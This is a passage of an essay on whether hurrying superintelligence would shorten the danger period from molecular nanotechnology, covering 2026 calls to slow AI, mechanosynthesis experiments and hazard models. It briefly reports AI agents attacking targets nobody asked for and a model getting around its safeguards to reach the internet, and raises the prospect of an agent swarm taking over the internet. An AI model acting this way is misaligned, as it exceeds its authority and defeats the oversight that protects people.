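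*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compresses the events of 1925 to 2025 into ten years to show what such a decade might feel like. At that speed, the first atomic bomb test comes less than a year after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum from Khrushchev. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that the negotiators would probably have chosen a different and much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

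If everything sped up equally, history would run faster with the same results. But people can't think ten times faster, and politicians serve fixed terms. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, similarly compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree.

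The need for political agreement weakens the claim that a controlled superintelligence would shorten the vulnerability window. AI could reduce the engineering work on an active shield from decades to a year or two. It would do much less to speed up negotiations over who may own an assembler, who inspects the laboratories, and whether to release a shield into the soil, sea and air. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that new treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, and that superintelligence might not speed this up dramatically. Faster AI would shorten the period during which Bostrom's coalition of states has to restrict assemblers, but it would also give the coalition less time to form.

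Forethought lists atomically precise manufacturing as a destructive technology, alongside engineered pathogens, drone swarms and much larger nuclear arsenals. This manufacturing would have mainly constructive uses, but people could also use it to make the other weapons on the list and new ones such as non-biological viruses. Forethought infers from living cells that somebody could in theory design fast-replicating machines with no natural predators. It expects a technology explosion to raise the yearly risk of a global catastrophe significantly for many years.

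However, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also predicts that nanotechnology will come late in the explosion, and sees limited value in preparing for it now beyond training a few experts. If that is right, superintelligence will arrive before nanotechnology, as Bostrom prefers, without anybody hurrying it. Forethought considers dangers urgent if they arrive before superintelligence can help people deal with them. But because the explosion would compress so much progress into a decade, nanotechnology could still arrive soon, and earlier emergencies might have exhausted governments by then.

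Forethought thinks slower progress would give people more time to react. It doesn't claim that a compressed century would be worse than an ordinary one, because superintelligent advisers might improve decisions a good deal if politicians trusted and used them. The ways it suggests to slow progress include having a country with a comfortable lead slow down during the fastest period. Regulations such as compulsory safety tests could also slow progress, but they would probably need international agreement, because otherwise they would just help the countries that ignored them.

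The remaining suggestion is to start the explosion earlier. If companies improve AI software now, they leave less room for a sudden jump later and spread the same progress over more years. So someone who fears sudden change might want faster AI progress today to make it slower later. Bostrom's timing model supports a similar approach, since its best plan was to get a capable system right away and then pause. Both plans fail if nobody slows down later.

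### The calls to slow AI in 2026

Critics of slowing AI usually object that rivals won't slow down too. If a careful company stops, a careless one takes the lead, and if a careful country stops, a dictatorship may take it. In the autumn of 2026, leaders of the AI companies themselves began to ask for a slower pace, which is some evidence about whether rivals would slow down.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI, both about people failing to control it. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm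 could take over the whole internet.

Amodei said that calls for a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about later, dangerous ones. With current models to study, he believed that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On McAleese's straight line, the same delay would reduce it by only one or two percentage points. If Amodei is right, a delay is worth much more once researchers have powerful systems to examine. He heads a company that sells AI, so he has a commercial interest in a slowdown that stops short of a halt.

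Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading company with an employee's access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and governments would seek agreements with other countries, including dictatorships. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he said that companies might need limited antitrust exemptions to cooperate in this way, and that international agreements would have to address the risk of secret cheating.

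The industry didn't slow down straight away. In early November, ABC News (*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026) reported one group's claim that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. In the weekly newsletter *AI #196*, Mowshowitz noted new versions of OpenAI's Astra and Sol models later that month and favourable reactions to Google's Gemini Neon.

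On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had postponed pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the longest and most expensive stage in making a model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that no security incident prompted the decision. On the same day Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed adjustable limits on how far superintelligence should surpass human intelligence. OpenAI had already delayed training of its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

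Anthropic's delay lasts about six weeks and can be extended. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research at the company continues and dozens of engineers have moved from making models more capable to safety and security work. At McAleese's rate, six weeks of alignment research would lower the AI risk by about a tenth of a percentage point. Even that reduction assumes the delay holds back superintelligence, which a pause at one company may not do.

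Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, because dictatorships must not build powerful AI first and because AI will have great benefits. He admits that a company in the lead speeds up the whole field, but thinks the lead gives it more power to move others towards safer practices. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

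These events weakly support the view that slowing down is possible. Two leading companies accepted delays that they knew would put them at some disadvantage, but the delays were short, and new models kept coming out. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei himself doesn't think self-regulation is enough, since one company that ignores the rules could endanger the public. He wants the rules to be compulsory, as they are for aircraft and medicines. A national law still wouldn't bind companies in other countries.

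### Bringing defences forward

Differential technological development requires less agreement about the pace of AI. Suppose the vulnerability window would open in 2060 and close in 2070. People could halve it without speeding up all technology, either by having defences ready five years earlier or by delaying dangerous replicators by five years.

McAleese uses this policy to answer the argument that superintelligence should come first so that it can help with everything else. Slowing nanotechnology instead of hurrying AI can still let superintelligence come first, without taking away any of the time researchers need for alignment. Slowing all the dangerous technologies together can delay superintelligence without exposing people to the others. He recognises that this would take coordination that may be hard to achieve.

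Speeding up defences takes less coordination than slowing AI, because a single well-funded group can speed up protective technologies, just as Yudkowsky says it can speed up AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends ultraviolet lamps that disinfect the air in buildings, stocks of protective equipment, and networks to detect new pathogens. It also recommends building some uses of AI before others, so that tools that check claims, forecast events or advise governments could be in wide use before the most dangerous technologies arrive.

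Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, calls his version of this policy "coceleration", which means accelerating safety together with capabilities. He includes kinds of safety that companies have no reason to sell or may even oppose. He also stresses the order in which inventions appear. For example, an effective missile shield would have very different effects if it came before many countries had long-range missiles than if it came after.

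According to Diario TI, Amodei wants a law requiring a company that trains a much more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next generation. The company could still use the model for safety work during the wait, so defenders would get the first use of each new system. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Governments could in principle adopt a similar rule for nanotechnology, under which people would use new AI systems to work on detecting replicators before using them to design assemblers.

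Anthropic has adopted a much weaker version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared the AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He likened Amodei's September proposal to slowing down to 50, but changed that to 85 after reading about the 14 days. He thinks the driver has to stop. The rule does show how a company could separate protective uses of a model from dangerous ones, but two weeks is very little time to discover and fix a serious problem.

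It may often be impossible to separate defensive technology from dangerous technology. Nielsen quotes a 1955 essay by the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together everywhere that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". Software that designs parts for a shield against replicators could also design parts for a replicator, and a controlled superintelligence could design both.

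Von Neumann's claim is too sweeping for some technologies. A lamp that kills airborne germs, for example, hardly helps anyone make a pathogen. Nanotechnology fits his description better, because Drexler's shields couldn't be built until assemblers exist. People could prepare inspection agreements, sealed laboratories and perhaps detectors in advance, but not the shields. So a defence-first policy can shorten the gap between dangerous nanoreplicators and defences against them, but it probably can't eliminate the gap in advance, as it might for some pandemics.

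Selective steering must also deal with people who use a controlled AI for bad ends. Nielsen argues that the power an AI confers matters more than whether it obeys its operator, since a perfectly obedient system could serve a doomsday cult. He expects superintelligence to speed up the discovery of what he calls "recipes for ruin", simple instructions, cheap to follow, that would let a small group do catastrophic damage to humanity. If he is right, a widely available superintelligence could open the vulnerability window years before it helped anyone close it, even if every copy obeyed its user.

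Some replicators might defeat every defence. Nielsen thinks this is plausible for a form of grey goo that is easy to make and hard to stop. He considers the origin of life and the microbes that filled the atmosphere with oxygen to be natural precedents. The only protection against such a replicator would be to keep anyone from developing it. Faster work on shields would then achieve nothing, whoever did it, and a controlled superintelligence could help only by finding and stopping people who tried to build the replicator.

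## The case that dangerous nanoreplicators are unlikely, unnecessary or far off

The arguments about timing assume that somebody will eventually be able to build a dangerous nanoreplicator. Sceptics doubt this for several reasons, which people often confuse. Some think such machines can't work. Others think they could work, but that useful nanotechnology doesn't need them, so nobody would have one unless they deliberately built it. Others expect molecular nanotechnology to take a very long time.

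These views have different consequences for the vulnerability window. Suppose the first molecular factory starts work in year $F$, dangerous replicators become possible $a$ years later, and somebody deploys an adequate shield $b$ years after the factory starts. The window then lasts $b - a$ years. If replicators are impossible, there is no window. If they are possible but unnecessary, engineers don't get a replicator as a by-product of the factory, so $a$ is larger and the window is shorter or never opens. If nanotechnology is just far off, $F$ is later but the window is the same length.

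### Fat fingers, sticky fingers and jostling molecules

The best-known objections to assemblers came from Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he pointed out that a chemical reaction involves perhaps a dozen atoms around the one that moves. He thought an assembler would need a separate finger to control each of those atoms, and fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit. They would also be sticky. An atom that bonds to a finger firmly enough to be carried may not come off in the right place.

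Drexler answered in a 2003 exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News* that assemblers wouldn't have such fingers. Like an enzyme, a tool would bring one reactive molecule to the right spot, and ordinary chemical forces would then cause the reaction. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water, which rules out many of the products Drexler wanted. He said that without an enzyme, pushing two molecules together doesn't make them react the way you want. Drexler thought it often would, because holding molecules in position prevents most of the encounters that cause side reactions.

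The physicist Richard Jones has a different worry. At room temperature molecules jostle one another constantly, so small parts shake, bend and stick. Living cells exploit this motion, whereas Drexler's gears and bearings would have to resist it. Drexler's answer is to make the parts very stiff. The tip of an arm with stiffness $k_s$ at temperature $T$ typically strays from its target by

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{k_B T}{k_s}},$$

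where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre strays by about 0.02 nanometres, much less than the 0.15-nanometre length of a bond between two carbon atoms. An arm a hundred times floppier strays by 0.2 nanometres and would often miss. So heat doesn't rule out a sufficiently rigid machine, but the formula doesn't deal with friction, stray molecules or surfaces that rearrange themselves.

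Open Philanthropy, a foundation, looked into the risks of nanotechnology in 2015 and found no scientific consensus on whether the machines Drexler proposed are possible even in principle. Nobody it interviewed thought the exchange between Drexler and Smalley was conclusive. Britain's Royal Society had earlier been dismissive, saying it had seen no evidence for such machines in the peer-reviewed literature. The US National Academy of Sciences found no specific errors in Drexler's calculations, but said that the speed, error rates and efficiency of future factories "cannot be reliably predicted at this time".

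### What experimenters have built

Mechanosynthesis means building something by pushing atoms or molecules into place so that they bond. In 1989, researchers at IBM spelled out the company's name by moving single xenon atoms, but those atoms only rested on a metal surface. An assembler would have to make and break strong chemical bonds.

In the early 2000s, Freitas and Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration, whose goal was to have commercial molecular factories by 2030. Most of its work was theoretical. In one early simulation, a tool that was supposed to leave a pair of carbon atoms on diamond failed in four runs out of five, though later simulations did better. The project's only experimental group, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurry images. It then switched to silicon, which is much easier to clean and image.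 Publications on the subject nearly stopped after 2013, and in 2023 Moriarty said that nobody had assembled even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure with the kind of microscope his group used.

The research continued, though it could easily have seemed dead. Snodin (2022), in *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, noted a project at Canadian Bank Note, a company that prints money and passports. (EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.) The company's subsidiary, CBN Nano Technologies, began to publish striking results in 2025, and Freitas and Merkle are now among the many co-authors of its papers.

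The company uses a scanning tunnelling microscope, which normally maps a surface by moving a fine metal tip just above it and measuring the current that crosses the gap. Researchers seldom know exactly how the atoms at the tip's end are arranged, which makes precise chemistry very difficult. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, avoided this problem by swapping the roles of tip and surface. Their tip is a blunt piece of silicon, and its clean, flat end, tens of nanometres across, is the workpiece. Tall molecules stand below it, each with three legs that grip the surface and a pair of carbon atoms on top. Each molecule acts as a needle that images the tip.

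The molecules also serve as the tools. A voltage knocks a protective iodine atom off the carbon pair, which leaves the pair highly reactive. The researchers line the molecule up with a chosen atom, switch off the voltage, bring the two together until a bond forms, and pull them apart. In the first demonstration, the molecule carried off a single hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials.

Cowie, Deimert and colleagues then used the method to add atoms (*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, 2026). They coated the silicon with hydrogen, removed two hydrogen atoms to make a reactive site, and brought a carbon pair towards it in steps of 0.05 nanometres, taking an image after each step. When they pulled back, the pair usually stayed at the site. They arranged nine pairs in an X, and bonded new pairs to ones already placed to make chains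 of four carbon atoms.

The same tool was much less reliable on bare silicon. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, found that it left its carbon behind only about half the time and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. They then redesigned the tool to remove silicon atoms deliberately, replacing one of its germanium atoms with carbon and shortening its legs. The new tool kept its carbon pair and pulled out a silicon atom every time.

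| Task | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 | 96% |
| Leave a carbon pair on bare silicon | 107 of 197 | 54% |
| Leave a carbon pair at a prepared site | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Leave a second pair beside the first | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one of the pairs to a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair too | 27 of 32 | 84% |
| Remove one silicon atom with the redesigned tool | 163 of 163 | 100% |

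These experiments are good evidence against the strongest form of Smalley's objection, because they show that a single tool can make a chosen bond at a chosen place without water or an enzyme. Stickiness is a real problem, but chemists can reduce it by preparing the site or redesigning the tool. They can't yet do this from calculations alone. Cowie and colleagues calculated that the carbon bonded slightly more strongly to the tool than to the silicon, yet it nearly always came off the tool.

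Jones's worries remain. The carbon experiments took place at about −269 °C, and only the removal of silicon has also worked at about −196 °C. All of the work needed an extremely good vacuum. Even in that cold, Blue and colleagues saw silicon atoms spontaneously rearrange after the team removed some neighbouring atoms.

These experiments also involve very few atoms. Multiplying the four success rates for the eight-atom carbon pattern gives about a 70% chance that the whole sequence works the first time. Drexler allowed a billion atoms for a replicator. If a machine placed them one at a time and couldn't correct mistakes, it would need an error rate below about one in 1.4 billion to have an even chance of making a perfect copy. The 163 straight successes in removing silicon are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 2%. A real design could tolerate some errors and repair others, and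 Blue and colleagues have already removed a silicon atom that one step had accidentally knocked loose. But each of their tools works only once, and a person or a computer has to inspect the result before moving to a fresh one, whereas Drexler's assembler would place a million atoms a second.

The results come from a company that wants to sell the technology, has applied for patents, and doesn't make the underlying data public. Even a sympathetic commentary, Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, says the experiments don't amount to a molecular assembler. Moriarty's 2023 remark is also still nearly true, since the four-carbon chains are a small step off the surface and Cowie and colleagues themselves describe building extended structures away from it as a key challenge.

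Their results also support the feasibility of factories more than that of free-living replicators. A factory could keep its machinery in a cold vacuum, while a replicator would have to work outdoors, in heat and damp, with whatever chemicals it found. Living cells show that some molecular machines can work in such conditions, so the objections apply to rigid artificial replicators, not to all replicators.

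### What the doubts about feasibility are worth

Snodin, who has a relevant doctorate and had done about nine months' full-time work on the subject, put rough numbers on these doubts. He gave a 50% chance that a complex system of stiff molecular machinery working in a vacuum is possible. He gave 5–25% for a version that would transform the economy, defined as one that makes a wide range of excellent products for $1,000 a kilogram or less and produces its own weight in goods within three days. For "advanced nanotechnology", a wider category that includes softer and less mechanical designs with similar powers, he guessed 20–70%. He called all these numbers very unstable and said they came from fairly shallow thinking.

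Partial doubt about whether advanced nanotechnology is possible weakens the case for hurrying AI roughly in proportion. The earlier made-up example used a 20% nanotechnology risk. If that figure assumes advanced nanotechnology is possible, and there is a 70% chance that it is, the risk falls to 14%. The extra AI risk needed to cancel the benefit of hurrying then falls from about 13 percentage points to about 9. With a 20% chance, the nanotechnology risk is 4% and the extra AI risk needed is about 2.5 points.

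If physics rules out rigid nanomachines, even a superintelligence couldn't use them as shields or weapons, whether or not anyone controlled it. But if they are only difficult to make, a superintelligence may solve problems that people have failed to solve.

### Factories that don't need replicators

Drexler's assemblers of 1986 were small machines that could copy themselves. By the time he wrote his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), he had a design for a factory. Freitas and Merkle describe how it would take in a solution of small organic molecules, then sort and orient them. Mill-like machines would join the molecules into small parts. Robotic arms would then join these into larger parts over ten stages, with bigger machines at each stage. The factory would deliver a roughly one-kilogram product about an hour after starting.

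Engineers would still need an enormous number of tiny machines to fill such a factory, and copying is the obvious way to get them. But the machines needn't be able to copy themselves unaided. Freitas and Merkle describe a scheme in which robotic arms on two facing surfaces build more arms, so their number goes from one to two, then four, then eight. The arms depend on ready-made parts, outside power, and signals from an external computer, so an arm that fell off the surface would be useless.

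In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Drexler and Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, concluded that a molecular factory would not need to move around, live off natural materials, or evolve. Its owner could tell it to make another factory, so production could still grow exponentially. *Nanosystems* envisages production systems that double in under three hours, about a 400-fold increase in a day. This growth would stop as soon as people stopped supplying feedstock, power and space.

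That is a convincing answer to the fear of accidents. A faulty factory might ruin its products or catch fire, but it couldn't turn into a machine that feeds on plants, any more than a faulty car could start finding its own fuel.

Deliberate misuse remains possible, because a factory that can make almost anything can probably make parts for a replicator. Phoenix and Drexler accepted that somebody could use advanced nanotechnology to build one, but thought it would be very difficult and that there would be little reason to try. They wanted governments to prohibit anything resembling a dangerous replicator. In *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, Phoenix and Treder (2003) proposed fairly large, self-contained factories under central control, which they thought people could use widely without danger. Drexler later suggested to Open Philanthropy that factories could be limited to a range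 of products that excludes weapons.

Such controls might well stop criminals and hobbyists, but not the government that holds the controls or a group that builds its own factory without them. They are therefore open to Bostrom's objection that a ban on dangerous replicators has to prevent every violation. Phoenix himself thinks somebody will probably try to make grey goo eventually.

Still, the design of the first assembler affects how long the window lasts. Under design-ahead, dangerous replicators might appear almost as soon as the first assembler did. If the first assembler is a fixed factory, somebody has to develop everything a replicator needs to survive outdoors, and defenders can use factories of their own in the meantime. Suppose a shield takes fifteen years to develop and deploy once factories exist. The window would last fifteen years if replicators were available immediately,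 but only five if they took ten years of deliberate work. However, defenders would have to start before anyone had shown them a dangerous replicator, and governments might not spend much on defence that early.

Drexler and Phoenix both told Open Philanthropy that other risks from molecular manufacturing are more likely than grey goo and would probably arrive before it. Factories that copy themselves on command could make new kinds of drones very cheaply, or centrifuges for enriching uranium. A shield against replicators would not protect against either. If these are the main dangers, states need inspection and arms control more than a shield, and a controlled superintelligence would shorten the dangerous period only to the extent that it helped them reach agreement.

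Whether replicators are unnecessary also depends on who is building. Phoenix and Drexler's argument is about what companies and armies have reason to make. A controlled AI would serve its operators' aims, but it might remove much of the difficulty that protects us from the few people who want replicators. An uncontrolled AI might have a use for machines that can survive without human supplies, and replicators could meet that need.

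### How long it might take

Drexler and Phoenix, two of the five people Open Philanthropy interviewed, thought that with substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed, engineers might within a decade develop a form of molecular manufacturing powerful enough to pose serious risks. The other three, including Jones and Moriarty, expected it to take longer. More than ten years have passed and nobody has built an assembler, though researchers still don't agree on how to proceed.

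Researchers disagree about where to start. Moriarty favoured microscopes that place atoms one by one. Drexler and Jones preferred to begin with soft materials such as DNA and proteins, which fold themselves into useful shapes, although Jones doubted that soft machines could build hard ones. Snodin also considered microscopes the less promising route, but noted in 2022 that nobody had yet used a protein structure to hold molecules in position for assembly. The carbon patterns on silicon are therefore a poor measure of overall progress, because researchers could achieve little with microscopes and still reach molecular manufacturing through biology.

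Snodin guessed that humanity had covered about 10% of the distance to molecular manufacturing in 35 years. At that pace, the rest would take more than 300 years. He expected the pace to increase, and his median date for advanced nanotechnology, if it is possible, was about 2110. The economist Robin Hanson had guessed in 2013 that it would take 100–300 years.

For the period up to 2040, Snodin distinguished between cases with and without transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. He guessed a 1–2% chance that advanced nanotechnology arrives by 2040 without transformative AI coming first. To find the chance that it arrives by 2040 after such AI, he multiplied three guesses:

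$$0.16 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 \approx 3\%.$$

The 16% is the chance of transformative AI by 2040, the 50% is the chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible, and the 40% is the chance that AI then leads to it before 2040. Adding the two cases gives 4–5%. Snodin described these numbers as "very made up and not stable". The chance of a dangerous replicator by 2040 must be lower, since someone with the technology would still have to develop one.

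The results from Ottawa are a reason to raise these estimates a little. Snodin thought that if the technology itself proved easier than it looked, the most likely reason might be surprisingly quick progress with microscopes. But he already knew about the Canadian project, and arranging 18 carbon atoms in a pattern is still very far from building a factory.

His guess about AI affects the result much more. He invited readers to substitute their own, and a reader who puts the chance of transformative AI by 2040 at 60% would get 12% instead of 3%. Almost all of the chance that nanotechnology arrives by 2040 would then come from cases where AI arrives first, though the calculation doesn't cover whether anyone would control that AI.

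If advanced nanotechnology is far off, people have time to watch for warning signs before deciding whether it is a reason to hurry AI. Snodin expects many years of obvious work before it arrives, and the people Open Philanthropy interviewed thought a close observer of the field would almost certainly see danger coming, unless a government ran a huge secret project. Waiting is safe only if the warning comes early enough for people to build a superintelligence carefully and then use it to prepare defences. But Snodin also thought transformative AI might speed up research so much that there would be little warning.

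## When faster progress shortens the window and when it lengthens it

Bostrom expects superintelligence to shorten the vulnerability window by making the "progress curve for nanotechnology much steeper". If replicators and defences follow the same curve, they speed up together. But AI might help one much more than the other, and it might do little to speed up the deployment of a shield.

### A formula for the window

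A simple model shows how much this matters. It is an illustration with made-up numbers, not a forecast.

Suppose dangerous replicators are $E_o$ years of research away at today's pace (the $o$ stands for offence) and an adequate defence is $E_d$ years away. AI makes the two kinds of research $s_o$ and $s_d$ times as fast. Once the defence works in tests, people need another $L$ years to deploy it, and AI doesn't change that. Replicators become possible after $E_o/s_o$ years and the defence is in place after $E_d/s_d + L$ years, so the vulnerability window lasts

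$$W = \frac{E_d}{s_d} + L - \frac{E_o}{s_o}$$

years, or zero if the result is negative.

Suppose replicators need 20 years of research, while defences need 30 years of research and two more to deploy. Without help from AI, replicators arrive in year 20 and defences in year 32, leaving a 12-year window. The table gives the results for several kinds of acceleration.

| Speed of offence | Speed of defence | Window opens | Window closes | Length |
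|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | Today's | Year 20 | Year 32 | 12 years |
| 10 times | 10 times | Year 2 | Year 5 | 3 years |
| 100 times | 100 times | After 2.4 months | After 2.3 years | 2.1 years |
| 10 times | 2 times | Year 2 | Year 17 | 15 years |
| 2 times | 10 times | Never | – | None |

The second row is the case Bostrom has in mind. The window shrinks from 12 years to three, though it also opens 18 years sooner. Going from a tenfold to a hundredfold speedup shortens the window by less than one more year, because deployment takes up nearly all of the remaining time. In the fourth row, AI speeds up defensive research, but the window still lengthens by three years because attackers get their replicators 18 years earlier than they would have without AI, while defenders get their shield only 15 years earlier.

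Bostrom's inference therefore requires AI to speed up offence and defence roughly evenly. If offence becomes ten times faster, the window is still shorter than 12 years as long as defence becomes more than 2.5 times faster. Even if AI produced a replicator overnight, making defence three times faster would keep the window at 12 years, because attackers have only 20 years of research to save. With a smaller starting gap between the two projects, the speedup in defence would have to be closer to the speedup in offence.

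The inference also depends on defence being the harder project, as Bostrom and Drexler both believe. Suppose defences needed only 15 years of research instead of 30. At today's pace the shield would be in place after 17 years, three years before the first replicator, so there would be no window. If AI made both kinds of research ten times faster, replicators would arrive after 2 years and the shield after 3.5. Speeding up both equally would create a window of a year and a half, because the defenders' head start in research would shrink from five years to six months while deployment would still take two years.

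In this model, the AI's arrival date doesn't affect the length of the window as long as the AI arrives by year 20, when replicators would arrive without it. If the AI comes today and makes everything ten times faster, the window lasts three years. If it comes ten years from now, replicators arrive in year 11 and the shield in year 14, so the window still lasts three years. After year 20, delay lengthens the window, to seven and a half years if the AI arrives in year 25. So hurrying AI shortens the window only if the AI would otherwise have arrived after the replicators. Delaying AI to any date up to year 20 leaves the length of the window unchanged and gives governments longer to prepare.

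The formula can underestimate the window because it allows defenders to finish a shield before anyone has an assembler. Drexler thought shields would need parts that only assemblers can make. Suppose the last ten years' worth of defensive research has to wait for the first assembler, and dangerous replicators become possible at the same moment. In the last row of the table, that research would start in year 10 and take one year, and deployment would take two more. The window would last three years, however far ahead the defenders were with everything else.

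All of this assumes that people control the AI and decide what it works on. An uncontrolled superintelligence would have no obvious reason to help with the shield, and a shield designed to stop terrorists probably wouldn't stop it.

### Danger in each year of the window

How much a shorter window reduces the risk depends on how dangerous each year of it is. Economists multiply the yearly rate of a danger by the number of years to get the cumulative hazard, $H$. The probability that the disaster happens is $1 - e^{-H}$, which is slightly less than $H$ when $H$ is small. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses this method for the risk of losing control of AI, and it works just as well for replicators.

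Suppose the yearly hazard of an unstoppable release is again 2%. The 12-year window has a cumulative hazard of 0.24, which gives about a 21% chance of disaster. The chance is 6% for the three-year window and 26% for the 15-year window.

But AI might also change the yearly danger. If it made attacks four times as likely, the three-year window would have a yearly danger of 8% and the same cumulative hazard of 0.24, so shortening the window would have no benefit. Such an increase is quite possible if anyone can ask a capable AI to design a replicator. On the other hand, a government could use AI to watch for people trying to build one. If that cut the danger to 0.5% a year, the risk over three years would be about 1.5%.

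Assuming a constant yearly danger is also too simple, because the danger would probably grow as the technology spreads. Suppose it starts at zero and rises steadily to 4% a year by the end of a 12-year window. The total risk is again 21%, but most of it falls in the later years. If the window closed after three years, the risk would therefore be only 1.5%, compared with 6% under a constant danger.

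This makes a short window look much better, provided that the technology doesn't spread faster. If AI also made the technology spread ten times as fast, the danger would reach 10% a year by the end of the third year, and the risk over the three years would be 14%. That is still better than 21%, but most of the improvement is lost. On Bostrom's argument, a controlled superintelligence held by one responsible government would therefore reduce the risk much more than the same AI on sale to everyone.

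### Danger in each step of research

Some dangers depend on how much research is done, rather than how long it takes. Drexler wanted researchers to test shields against real replicators in sealed laboratories, and any of those tests might go wrong. Suppose the tests needed to develop a shield would take ten years at today's pace, and each year's worth carries a 1% chance that a replicator escapes and can't be stopped. If AI makes the work ten times faster, researchers do all the tests in one year, and the risk during that year is about ten times higher. The total chance of disaster is just under 10% in both cases.

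Speed makes no difference here because the danger depends on how many tests people do, and they need the same number however fast they work. Faster research would reduce the danger only if AI also made each test safer or made some tests unnecessary, perhaps by simulating them. It would increase the danger if people hurried and took less care.

Bostrom's state risks and step risks can be present at once. Faster progress reduces the risk of deliberate release, which depends mostly on how long people have the opportunity, but not the risk of laboratory accidents, which depends mostly on how many experiments are run.

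Gan makes the same division for AI. An AI system already in use can do harm in any month, whereas training a more capable one carries a risk that doesn't depend on how fast it happens. Slowing down therefore adds months of exposure to existing systems without removing any of the dangerous steps. In a scenario from *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), AI development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, and each kind of danger contributes half of the cumulative hazard. If the same progress took twice as long and nobody learned anything in the extra time, the chance of catastrophe would rise to 87.5%.

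The argument for slower AI is that it gives people time to learn how to reduce the danger. In the same scenario, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. A year of this research before development began would lower the 75% to about 39%. These figures come from an assumed scenario, and Gan notes that nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides.

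### Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner turn the argument for speed into a general theory of technology, without singling out nanotechnology. They find that faster progress usually makes it less likely that an existential catastrophe ever happens, and they credit Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with having made the point informally.

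In the simplest version, the yearly danger depends only on how advanced technology is. If $A$ is the level of technology and $\delta(A)$ is the yearly danger at that level, the cumulative hazard over all future time is

$$X = \int \delta(A_t)\,dt = \int \frac{\delta(A)}{\dot{A}}\,dA,$$

where $\dot{A}$ is the speed of progress. The chance that humanity survives is $e^{-X}$.

The second form of the integral adds up each level's yearly danger multiplied by the time spent there, so going through a level twice as fast halves its contribution. This holds even if new technology makes the world more dangerous at first. Faster progress would reach the dangerous levels sooner and also leave them sooner, although people living through the acceleration would see the yearly danger rise and might reasonably conclude that progress was a mistake.

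If technology eventually makes the world safe quickly enough, $X$ is finite and faster progress reduces it. If it doesn't, $X$ is infinite and catastrophe is certain, so faster progress can't make it more likely. Stopping progress at a dangerous level also makes catastrophe certain in this model, because the same yearly danger continues forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that sends the world back to the technology of 1924. The danger might be lower at first, but people would then have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

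In the earlier example, this model gives an even larger benefit from speed than the second row of the table. It speeds up every stage, including deployment, so a tenfold acceleration would cut the 12-year window to 1.2 years and the risk from 21% to 2.4%. The window formula gives three years and 6% because deployment still takes two years.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the result applies only to a perfectly balanced acceleration, and give an example of what can happen otherwise. Suppose the yearly danger in year $t$ is $A_t x_t$, where $A_t$ is a technology that makes the world more dangerous and $x_t = 1/(1+t)^2$ represents protective policies and tools that improve only with calendar time. If technology grows as $(1+t)^k$, the yearly danger is $(1+t)^{k-2}$. With $k = 0.5$, the cumulative hazard over all future time is 2, and humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving indefinitely.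 With $k = 1.5$, the yearly danger still falls, but so slowly that the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance of surviving indefinitely is zero.

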